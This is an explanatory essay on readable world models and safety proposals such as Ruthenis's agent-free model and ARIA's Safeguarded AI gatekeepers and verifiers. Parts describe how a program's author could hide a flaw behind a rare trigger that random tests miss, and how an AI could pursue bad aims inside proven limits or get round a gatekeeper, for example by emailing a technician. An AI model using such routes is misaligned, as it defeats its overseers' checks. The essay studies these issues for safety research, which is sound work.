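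The simulators show that a program too large for one person to read can still be open to inspection, because different people can check different parts. But engineers wrote each part of those simulators for a known purpose and tested it, and users complain when something on the screen moves wrongly. That history is a large part of why a programmer can trust a variable called `velocity`. A newly learned program may contain the same variable, but it has no such history. A better comparison would be a large program that a stranger handed over yesterday, which people can inspect, but slowly.

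An experiment could distinguish between the two positions. Researchers would plant wrong rules and wrong names in a learned program, then give one group of reviewers the program with its names and another group the same program with random strings in their place. If people can read structure without names, both groups should find many of the wrong rules. Wentworth's argument implies that reviewers who see the names will miss most of the wrong names unless they can compare the symbols with the world.

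### A rule that random play misses

Reading a learned program matters partly because tests can miss important errors, as Javier Aguilar Martín shows in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. He used the method of Lehrach and colleagues, in which a language model writes a game simulator and a planner uses it to choose moves. To pass the test, a simulator had to correctly predict every transition in a sample of about 40 games of random play. The planner then faced an opponent that planned with the true rules.

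For small games with complete rules, every simulator that passed the test was also correct, or very nearly so, on the positions the planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 transitions and found no error that could affect a planner.

To make the test fail, he needed a rule that random players rarely trigger and good players often do. He found a place for one in a small chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board, where each side has infantry, cavalry and a general and wins by capturing the enemy general. The extra rule concerns games that reach 100 moves with both generals alive: the side with more pieces wins, where the game would otherwise be a draw. It decides only 2.5% of random games, because random players usually lose a general early. Good players protect their generals, so their games last longer. (Aguilar Martín puts the share of such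 games that the rule decides at about half. That seems too high, since by his own measurements only 28% to 43% of them reach the limit.)

| Simulator used for planning | Passed the random test | Score against the true rules |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | – | 49.5% |
| Handwritten, without the extra rule | – | 40.4% |
| By GPT-5.4-mini, from rules that omit it | 9 of 20 | 34.5% |
| By GPT-5.4-mini, from complete rules | 20 of 20 | 47.1% |

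Draws count as half a win, and the scores for GPT-5.4-mini cover only the simulators that passed. The handwritten simulator isolates the effect of the missing rule, which lowered the score by about 9 percentage points over 2,400 games. Scores fell further with the language model's simulators, probably because they had other small faults.

A simulator without the rule was at least 98% accurate on the positions that its own planner visited. Its errors occurred only at the end of long games with unequal pieces. These were less than 1% of all positions, but they decide who wins. A planner that predicts a draw at move 100 has no reason to avoid falling a piece behind at move 98. Because average accuracy counts every position equally, it can be high even when the simulator is wrong about the one position that determines a plan's value.

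No simulator missing the rule passed the test when its sample included a game that the rule decided. All nine that passed without the rule had samples with no such game.

### How often a rare rule escapes

If a rule applies in a fraction $r$ of independent test cases, the chance that $N$ cases all miss it is

$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.0253$ and 40 games, this is 36%. Multiplying by the 9 points lost when the rule is missing gives an expected loss of about 3.3 points from relying on the test.

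Many tests count transitions instead of games. Suppose a rule applies in 1 of every 10,000 transitions:

| Transitions tested | Chance that the rule never comes up |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

A model without this rule would pass a test of 1,000 transitions nine times out of ten, and a test would need about 30,000 transitions to have a 95% chance of catching the omission. The true figures can be worse, because transitions from the same recording are not independent. Suppose that whenever the rule applies, it applies to ten transitions in a row, and that the 1,000 transitions come from 20 games of 50 moves. The test then misses the omission about 99% of the time.

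A planner can reach the rule much sooner. If it simulates 1,000 continuations of 50 moves before each decision, it goes through 50,000 transitions, and random exploration alone should meet the rule's conditions about five times per decision. The planner may meet them more often than that, because it favours continuations that look good and a wrong prediction may make a continuation look good.

Passing a test limits how often a model can be wrong. Aguilar Martín proves that if someone fixes the model before drawing $N$ independent test games, and the model passes all of them, then with 95% confidence the share of such games that would expose an error is at most $\ln(20)/N$, or about $3/N$. For 1,000 games that is 0.3%, thirty times the frequency of the rule in the table. The guarantee covers only situations drawn in the same way as the test, so it may not hold for those a planner reaches,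 because a planner doesn't choose its moves at random.

### What proof, targeted tests and reading add

The exhaustive check of tic-tac-toe covered every state, and a proof can do the same for worlds with too many states to list, as the proof of the Sokoban theory did for maps of any size. But a proof needs a statement of what counts as correct. Proving that the simulator of the chess-like game follows the incomplete rulebook exactly would not stop its planner from losing. Proofs that a program is consistent don't need a rulebook. For example, an attempt to prove that the four-rule lamp program never makes a lamp both on and off would fail, and the failure would reveal the case of the lamp with two switches.

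Targeted tests check a learned program in the situations a planner reaches, which random play can miss. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon in which each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and must make eight safe moves. The safe move depends on the player's own type, so making it reveals that type to the opponent. Each player then guesses the other's type. Random players get this far in only one game in 65,536. Aguilar Martín wrote a faulty model that reverses the opponent's type only in the final round. It passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 games it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent planner exposed the fault.

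That remedy requires the true game and a planner good enough to reach the important states. For a kitchen robot, it would mean letting the robot act and recording what happens, which is slow and may break things. A test game also covers only the kind of play that produced it, so a new planner needs new tests.

A test can't catch errors in functions that it never runs. Aguilar Martín used a version of tic-tac-toe where neither player can see the centre square, and left this restriction out of the written rules. The resulting simulator predicted every transition correctly, but the transition test never called its function for what a player sees, which was right only 2% of the time.

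Someone reading a program can see the lines that rarely run as easily as those that run often. To find out whether a simulator contained the extra rule, Aguilar Martín looked for it in the code, then confirmed the answer by checking how well the simulator played. A tester can also use the program's conditions to choose tests. A line that begins `if move == 100`, for example, can be tested at move 100, even if random play seldom gets there. A neural network provides no such list of special cases. But this works only for cases that the program distinguishes. Aguilar Martín knew which rule to look for. Someone who didn't know the game could read every line of the faulty simulator without noticing that the rule was missing.

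### Programs by an author nobody can read

The Apperception Engine returns the simplest acceptable theory that its search finds, so people know why it returned that one. People can't see why a language model wrote a particular program, because the reasons depend on its weights. But the finished program runs without the language model, and a proof about the program is valid whoever wrote it. An auditor can therefore judge the program on its merits, as they would judge code by an anonymous programmer.

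The language model's opacity matters more when people rely on the names, comments and explanations it supplies with the code. Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their nodes have no names and so nobody imagines they understand them. Names in a language model's code can give people that false impression. The model writes `is_safe` where an ILP system would write `p7`, but the name is no evidence that the function detects safety. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that language models can also produce persuasive explanations that don't reflect how they reached their conclusions, and recommends testing whether people can use what they have learned. On one such test, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that language models' explanations do not yet suffice to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which learners choose which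 examples to learn from. An auditor can remove the comments and replace the names, work out what each function does, and then compare these findings with the model's original names, comments and explanations.

A language model may also keep its reading of the rules when the data contradict it. Aguilar Martín gave language models 54 recorded transitions that depended on the rule missing from the chess-like game's written rules, and none of the resulting programs contained it. In 12 further runs, the error messages included the correct result alongside the program's wrong one, but all 12 programs still lacked the rule, even though the model had repaired everything else in nine of them. In one of two runs with Claude Sonnet, the model concluded that its treatment of these games as draws "already matched the specification". When the written rules included the missing rule, the models wrote it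 correctly at the first attempt. Aguilar Martín infers that language models translate rules but do not discover them. That is too general, since coding agents on the ARC-AGI-3 games, some of them also using GPT-5.4, worked out rules without a rulebook. An incomplete specification that looks complete may do more harm than having no specification.

People can also be wrong to blame the language model that wrote a program. In three games, simulators crashed in the function that infers hidden states, and Aguilar Martín first took this for a weakness of the model. The cause was his own specification, which required an input to be named `observation`, the name of an existing function. After he renamed the input `obs` and added a warning about such clashes, the crashes stopped. The choice of names can affect a Python program's behaviour only when two things share a name.

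The calculations above assume that a rule is rare by accident. An author that wanted to hide a flaw could choose a rare condition to trigger it, such as a particular arrangement of pieces on a particular turn. If the condition holds in one transition in a billion, a random test of a million transitions will miss it 99.9% of the time. Someone who reads the program branch by branch would find the condition if it were a plain `if` statement. It would be much harder to spot in arithmetic like `b-c-d-e+x+480`, which is hard to interpret even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

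## Two proposals to make AI safer with a readable world model

A readable world model makes AI safer only if someone uses it. Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes building a powerful world model with no agent attached, so that people can read it and act on what they learn. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using a world model to prove that an agent's actions are acceptable before it takes them.

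### Reading the world model and nothing else

Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) that being able to read and edit everything in an advanced AI's world model would be enough for researchers to align it, even if its plans and values stayed opaque.

His main reason is the "pointers problem". People care about things they can't measure directly, such as whether a vaccine in a fridge still works. Training needs something measurable, such as the fridge's thermometer reading, and an AI trained on that reading can score just as well by moving the thermometer next to the cooling element. If researchers could find the variable for the vaccine's condition in the AI's world model, they could use it to define the objective. They could then retrain the AI, or keep only the world model and train a new policy on top. Ruthenis also describes a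 fallback in which people study the world model without adding a policy, which is close to what he proposed two years later.

He expects the world model to be easier to read than the rest of an AI because every other part has to look things up in it. Those lookups require a consistent format, and a researcher who worked out the format could read the whole model at once. He also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners arrive at much the same concepts because the concepts reflect how the world is organized.

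Ruthenis acknowledges evidence against a single, consistent store of knowledge. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as being in Rome, but did not mention it when the topic was Rome. Ruthenis suspects that a unified world model either exists but nobody has found it, or becomes useful only in more capable systems. Repeating the experiment on current models would be a fair test of the second explanation.

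Ruthenis also leaves open what the objective should be in the 2023 argument, but suggests human values, a willingness to accept correction, or doing what people mean by their instructions, depending on which of these concepts are found in the model.

### A model with no agent

In the 2025 plan, Ruthenis wants a process that outputs a symbolic world model directly, so the plan no longer depends on looking inside an advanced AI. The model should contain, or help people work out, a way to get humanity past the danger from advanced AI, such as uploading minds, making adults more intelligent or aligning AI. It also has to be safe to run and structured so that a reader can find the relevant part without reading the rest. He compares reading it to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

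His case that such a model is possible begins with people. Human working memory is very limited, yet people understand bodies, economies and large programs by splitting them into parts. Ruthenis infers that the world itself divides into steps that are each simple given the ones before. In the terms of natural abstractions research, the low-level parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a system are independent once its high-level state $\Lambda$ is known:

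$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \Lambda)$$

(One of the people working on this theory is Wentworth, who argued that names make symbolic models look more interpretable than they are.)

Suppose 100 lamps are switched on and share one circuit in a town with frequent power cuts. If the hall lamp goes dark, the others probably have too. But someone who already knows whether the power is on learns nothing about the other lamps from the hall lamp. The state of the power supply is therefore the high-level state.

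Describing the lamps through their power supply also saves space. A record of every lamp over 1,000 time steps takes 100,000 bits, whereas a record of the power supply takes 1,000, plus a short rule that the lamps follow it. If one lamp was burnt out from the start, identifying it takes 7 more bits. A program that searches for the shortest description would therefore tend to introduce a variable for the power supply, even though no reading measures it directly. Ruthenis proposes to search in the same way for the shortest exact description of an enormous and varied body of data, measuring length in a language that people can read, such as Python.

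He divides the work into three problems. "Abstraction-learning" means finding the high-level variable when the low-level variables that carry it are known. He proposes separating information that several variables share, information that only one has, and information that exists only in a combination. The lamps share information about the power supply. A staircase lamp with two switches illustrates a combination, because you need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the lamp is on.

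He uses "truesight" to mean recognizing a known object even when the raw data representing it change. For example, in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, a pattern called a glider moves across the grid, so different cells make it up at different times. The remaining problem is to divide raw data into samples of the same kind of thing. This is circular, because a learner needs many samples to learn an abstraction but needs the abstraction to find the samples.

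In September 2025, Ruthenis considered the theory of abstraction-learning well developed. He had not formalized truesight and had only preliminary ideas about assembling the samples. His optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years. He said that AI systems with superhuman mathematical ability could save years of work, but only on the parts of the theory that have been formalized. The agenda describes no working system, even for something as small as the lamps.

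### The shortest description may be hard to read

The shortest description of the world might use concepts that people don't have. Ruthenis accepts this and expects the search to define a new language first, then write the world model in it:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{Python}}(\text{new language}) + L_{\text{new}}(\text{world model})$$

The new language is worth defining if it shortens the model by more than the length of its definition. Ruthenis argues that because the definition has to be short in Python, it will build up from familiar terms in small steps. A reader could start anywhere in the model, follow the definitions back to plain Python, and work forward again. He argues that using a neural network to define the language would make the definition long, since every weight adds to it.

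How much the penalty on weights counts against a network depends on the amount of data. At 8 bits per number, Dreamer 4's dynamics model takes up 12.8 billion bits, and its training video comes to about $10^{15}$ bits before compression. The network would make up for its own length by shortening the description of that video by a little over 0.001%. So the penalty excludes a network only if a shorter symbolic description exists and the search finds it. The whole argument depends on the world having such a description.

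One commenter on the agenda readily believed that some languages are more readable than neural networks, but found it much harder to believe that any language could make everything compressible readable. Some Python programs are very hard to understand, and shorter ones can be worse; the students in the 2018 experiments did worst on the short "ancestor" program. Ruthenis replied that part of his hope is that describing our universe doesn't require such programs. He expects some "code-golfing" (shortening a program at the expense of clarity) but thinks practical adjustments can reduce it.

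He also claims that readability should add only a fixed amount to a model's length, however large the model, because any general-purpose programming language can run programs from any other through an interpreter of fixed size. The premise is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. A few hundred lines of Python can run a neural network with billions of weights. Together, the code and weights form a Python description of the network that is barely longer than the weights alone, but the weights are no easier to understand.

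### Whether it could be built in time

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, objected that the plan seems to need a revolution in program induction, the search for programs that explain data. He pointed out that researchers in this field have long used neural networks, and that many are cognitive scientists who already study hierarchical representations. One of his examples was a paper he wrote with Kryven, Curtis and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive maps are generative programs*. In its experiment, 30 people looked for hidden exits in mazes made of repeated units. They tended to search unit by unit, although this was not always the most efficient route. The paper models this behaviour by having GPT-4 write Python programs that rebuild a maze from a few fragments, with shorter descriptions scoring better. A planner then solves each fragment once and reuses the solution.

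The study supports Ruthenis's claim that people break the world into reusable parts. It also supports Wyeth's point, because it already combines compression, hierarchy and readable code, yet its worlds are still small grids.

Ruthenis answered that a problem can be hard with one field's tools and easy with another's, just as nobody reached 120 kilometres per hour by breeding faster horses. He plans to draw on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), information theory and natural abstractions. Wyeth replied that he did not know which results Ruthenis meant or whether natural abstractions research had produced a practical algorithm. Ruthenis then offered to give his reasons privately, since publishing them might be unwise. That may be prudent, but outsiders can judge only his public argument.

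Another commenter disputed the starting point, arguing that people can't read most of their own world models. They ride bicycles without being able to explain how, painters need years to learn to draw what they see, and children speak grammatically long before anyone teaches them grammar. Ruthenis replied that people can still retrieve and reason with an enormous number of concepts, including everything in science. The commenter answered that science is a poor comparison because many people build it together, so only the steps they can explain to each other accumulate. An individual scientist's mental steps, such as a feeling for which experiment to try, are often much harder to explain.

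He accepted that people would learn a great deal from a superhuman world model as readable as their own, but doubted that it could compete with ordinary AI. His guess, which he called wild and which is not based on data, was that a readable world model from a hypothetical GPT-10 would be about as useful as GPT-6. The component tests on ARC-AGI-3 don't settle whether a readable model could compete, because every test relied on a language model. Requiring an explicit program lowered scores in some of these tests and raised them in others.

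Another objection was that methods that need people to interpret things tend to lose to methods that only need more computation, because computing power grows quickly and the number of researchers does not. Ruthenis replied that his process would be automatic until the last step, when people would need to read only the parts of the finished model relevant to their question. The objector doubted that anyone could automate the earlier steps without first automating AI research in general, in which case the plan would be more useful to AIs doing research than to human researchers.

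Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that powerful predictors have to be complex came up in the same discussion. Ruthenis answers that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it because they can find the page they need. This answer is convincing up to a point. The theorem rules out a short world model but leaves open whether a long one can be well organized.

### Whether it would be safe

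A world model without an agent has no goals, so it seems safer than an AI that acts. But Ruthenis himself warns that creating the model requires a very strong optimization process, which might develop aims of its own. People could inspect the finished model, but that wouldn't protect them while the process is still running.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone could build the world model without an agent. There are endless things to learn about the world, and Byrnes thinks that only an agent that wants something can tell which are worth learning. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts could study whether the wrinkles in a wool shirt depend on what the sheep ate. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data, for example by giving the process only biology, and could combine the model's concepts as needed, much as anyone can imagine a triangular light bulb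 without having stored the idea beforehand.

This handles the use of existing data better than the choice of which data to collect. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, OPINE-World's agent did much worse without its record of untested effects, mainly because it gathered too little evidence. If people have to run all the experiments, learning can go no faster than they can run them.

The data also contain agents. One commenter argued that an accurate model of the world must include the people and machines that shape it, and that a simulated agent, if capable enough, might realize it is in a simulation and try to influence whoever reads the results. Ruthenis lists this among the main failures to prevent. He suggests leaving agents out of the data, since a model of biology or physics might be enough for developing intelligence enhancement. He also expects the model to predict using abstractions, without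 simulating each agent in detail, as one can use the sine function without adding up its infinite series. The commenter doubted that people could remove agents so cleanly, because agents influence nearly every recorded observation.

A more ordinary danger is that someone else attaches an agent to the world model. Any method that produces such a powerful model would also be useful for training an AI to act, and a commenter recalled how quickly developers had done this with transformers. Ruthenis would share the sensitive parts only with people he trusts, but the commenter noted that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic might once have given the same answer.

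### A model, a specification and a verifier

The approach called guaranteed safe AI accepts that people will build agents and tries to control what they do. It has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks for a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. In its simplest form, the guarantee is a bound on risk:

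$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \epsilon$$

where $M$ is the world model, $\pi$ is the AI's plan or policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest risk that people are willing to accept. A gatekeeper then lets the AI act only when it has such a proof.

In 2025, Dalrymple's co-author Yoshua Bengio and other colleagues proposed a related system called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own, and would explain data with theories and answer questions with probabilities. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's action will cause harm.

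Checking a proof is comparatively easy even when finding it is very hard, so people don't have to trust the AI that finds it. Dalrymple, interviewed in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), adds that a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is an advantage over the tests that most code world models have to pass. However, the verifier doesn't check whether the world model and the specification are correct.

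### A proof about the wrong fridge

Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a vaccine fridge and tries to save electricity. The vaccine must never get warmer than 8 °C. The world model has two rules and the specification has one line:

```
cooling off   =>   temperature rises by 1 degree per hour
cooling on    =>   temperature falls by 1 degree per hour, to 4 at the lowest

always   temperature <= 8
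```

The fridge starts at 5 °C, and the AI proposes to leave the cooling off for two hours and then on for two. The model predicts a maximum of 7 °C, so the verifier accepts the plan. But a delivery arrives during the second hour, and somebody holds the door open, which adds 3 °C.

| Temperature after each hour (°C) | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan, as the model predicts it | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
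| The plan, with the delivery | 5 | 6 | **10** | **9** | 8 |
| Cooling left on, with the delivery | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The plan breaks the limit, though leaving the cooling on would have avoided this. The proof is correct for the world model it uses, but that model leaves out the fridge's door.

There are 16 ways to switch the cooling on or off over four hours, and the model predicts that 15 of them keep the vaccine cold enough. When the delivery is included, only seven do. The verifier would therefore approve eight schedules that break the limit, so the AI's choice of one was not just bad luck.

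Someone who works with the fridge might read the two rules and immediately ask about the door, but an auditor who has never seen a delivery probably wouldn't. A more cautious model could allow for unexplained warming, but the amount is hard to choose. If the model allows 3 extra degrees in any hour, the verifier rejects the AI's plan, but it also can't prove that leaving the cooling on is safe, because two such hours in a row would bring the fridge to 7 °C and then 9 °C. Allowing the extra warming only once in four hours gives the right answer in both cases, but whoever chooses that limit would need to know roughly how often deliveries come.

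More generally, let $\delta$ be the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters to the plan. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \epsilon + \delta$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, the bound is about 1%, and a better proof that reduces $\epsilon$ to one in a billion hardly changes it. The proof concerns only $\epsilon$, so an estimate of $\delta$ has to come from tests and expert judgement, and tests support that estimate only for situations like those tested.

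### The criticism and the reply

Andrew Dickson makes this objection in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about symbols, and that the physical world is too complicated to model and measure in the detail needed for strong guarantees against the most serious AI risks. For example, guaranteeing protection against an engineered virus would require modeling its effects on the human body, and nobody has a complete model of the body.

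Safeguarded AI, the field's largest funded effort, accepts much of this criticism in its reply. It is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit these carefully. She wants tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare the model's predictions with incoming observations. For scientific models of things like climate and epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

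A monitor would detect the open door when the thermometer read 10 °C instead of 7 °C. With hourly readings, this would be too late to keep the vaccine cold, and the plan switches the cooling back on at that point anyway. With readings every minute, the monitor could raise the alarm while the fridge was still within the temperature limit. So monitors help most when harm develops slowly and someone can still reverse it.

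The best evidence for proofs comes from software. In an earlier American programme called HACMS, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a crewed helicopter. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the processor that runs it, so a model of it can be much closer to complete than a model of a virus or a kitchen. This success answers Dickson's objection for computers, but not for most of the physical world. Another obstacle is that the effort needed for proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system. ARIA is betting that AI will reduce this effort.

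### What ARIA set out to do, and what it does now

ARIA's £59 million programme began in 2024. The aims in its first thesis were to show that AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

ARIA changed this plan as AI improved. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said in November 2025 that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The programme had been about to fund a team to train specialized AI for its tools, but he now expected ordinary models to soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled that phase and moved £18 million to the tools. It later also cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan assumed that companies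 might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with computer security.

This change shows that the second aim depended on AI companies and governments accepting slower or more limited systems, which no theorem could guarantee. It does not refute the idea of a gatekeeper.

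The tools are meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. Their common language has to cover chance, continuous change and neural networks, none of which the Apperception Engine's rules can express. Programs and proofs would go into a shared database that can reject new statements that lack a valid proof. ARIA has also funded mathematicians and computer scientists to work out the underlying theory, including languages for probabilistic programs.

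One of the techniques is the certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The fridge has a simple one. Suppose the controller must switch the cooling on whenever the temperature is above 7 °C and may do as it likes otherwise. The certificate is the claim that the temperature is at most 8 °C. Checking it takes two cases:

- From 7 °C or below, one hour without cooling leads to 8 °C at most.
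- From between 7 °C and 8 °C, the cooling is on, so an hour later the temperature is 7 °C at most.

If the claim holds now, it holds an hour later, and therefore for ever. The four-hour plan needed a simulation, while this argument covers every future hour at once. For a power grid, nobody could write such a certificate by hand, so Ammann proposes to train neural networks to find one and have a small, trusted program check it. (Someone opening the fridge door would invalidate this certificate as well.)

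The programme's clearest example of a world model so far is of pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, then built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. The team is now working with companies to develop applications. Interviews are slow, but they are one of the few ways to learn about details like the fridge door before they matter.

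Most of the newer work is on software. ARIA is supporting eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In its call for these projects, ARIA (2026) describes a formal proof as confining a system's behaviour to its specification. The programme runs until the end of 2027. The goal in the original thesis was to demonstrate a gatekeeper controlling an advanced AI in a physical setting, but ARIA does not list such a demonstration among its results.

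### From a readable model to an aligned agent

In the fridge example, a readable model lets an overseer see the predicted temperature for every hour and reject a plan before it starts. The model is also easy to correct. Once someone learns about the deliveries, adding one rule about the door changes every later prediction and proof. Nobody could correct a neural network's weights so specifically and be as confident that nothing else had changed.

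The two rules would be the same whether the AI wanted to protect the vaccine, save electricity or ruin the vaccine without getting caught. The specification rules out some results and lets the AI choose among the rest, in this case 15 of 16 schedules. With a larger system and a longer plan, the number of permitted choices becomes enormous, and an AI with bad aims could pursue those aims through choices that are all provably within the limit. A tighter specification leaves fewer choices, but people have to put more of what they care about into it.

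Sometimes the objective is readable too, like the reward function in WorldCoder. Someone still has to judge whether that reward matches what people want. A verifier also cannot determine which risks are acceptable. Ammann's programme includes research on how the people affected by a system could agree on this.

The planner can also cause trouble when both the model and the goal look reasonable. Suppose electricity costs most during working hours, which is also when deliveries arrive. A planner that saves money will switch the cooling off during those hours. It can therefore pick the hours in which the model is wrong without any information about the door. An overseer who checked the model only on nights and weekends would have found it accurate.

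Finally, the AI may not act on the model that people read. In the Tycho experiments, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 rarely followed plans made with the programs that modelled its games. It had other ways of choosing its moves and was not being deceptive, but someone who studied the programs would have learned little about why it made most of them.

Engineers can check for this by changing the model and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If they add a rule about the door and the AI still proposes the same schedule, its decisions come from somewhere else. They can also make every action pass through the model, as CGWM's planner and a gatekeeper both do. This works only if the AI has no other way to act. An AI that controls the cooling through a gatekeeper but can also send email could ask a technician to switch the cooling off. Even without such a route, Ammann points out, people who rely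 on someone else's proof need good reason to believe that it is about the system actually in use.

Ruthenis avoids these difficulties by leaving out the agent. People would choose the goal, make the plans and carry them out. But he needs the model to provide knowledge as powerful as a method for uploading minds. People would also have to act on that knowledge in a world the model describes incompletely, with no gatekeeper to check their plans.
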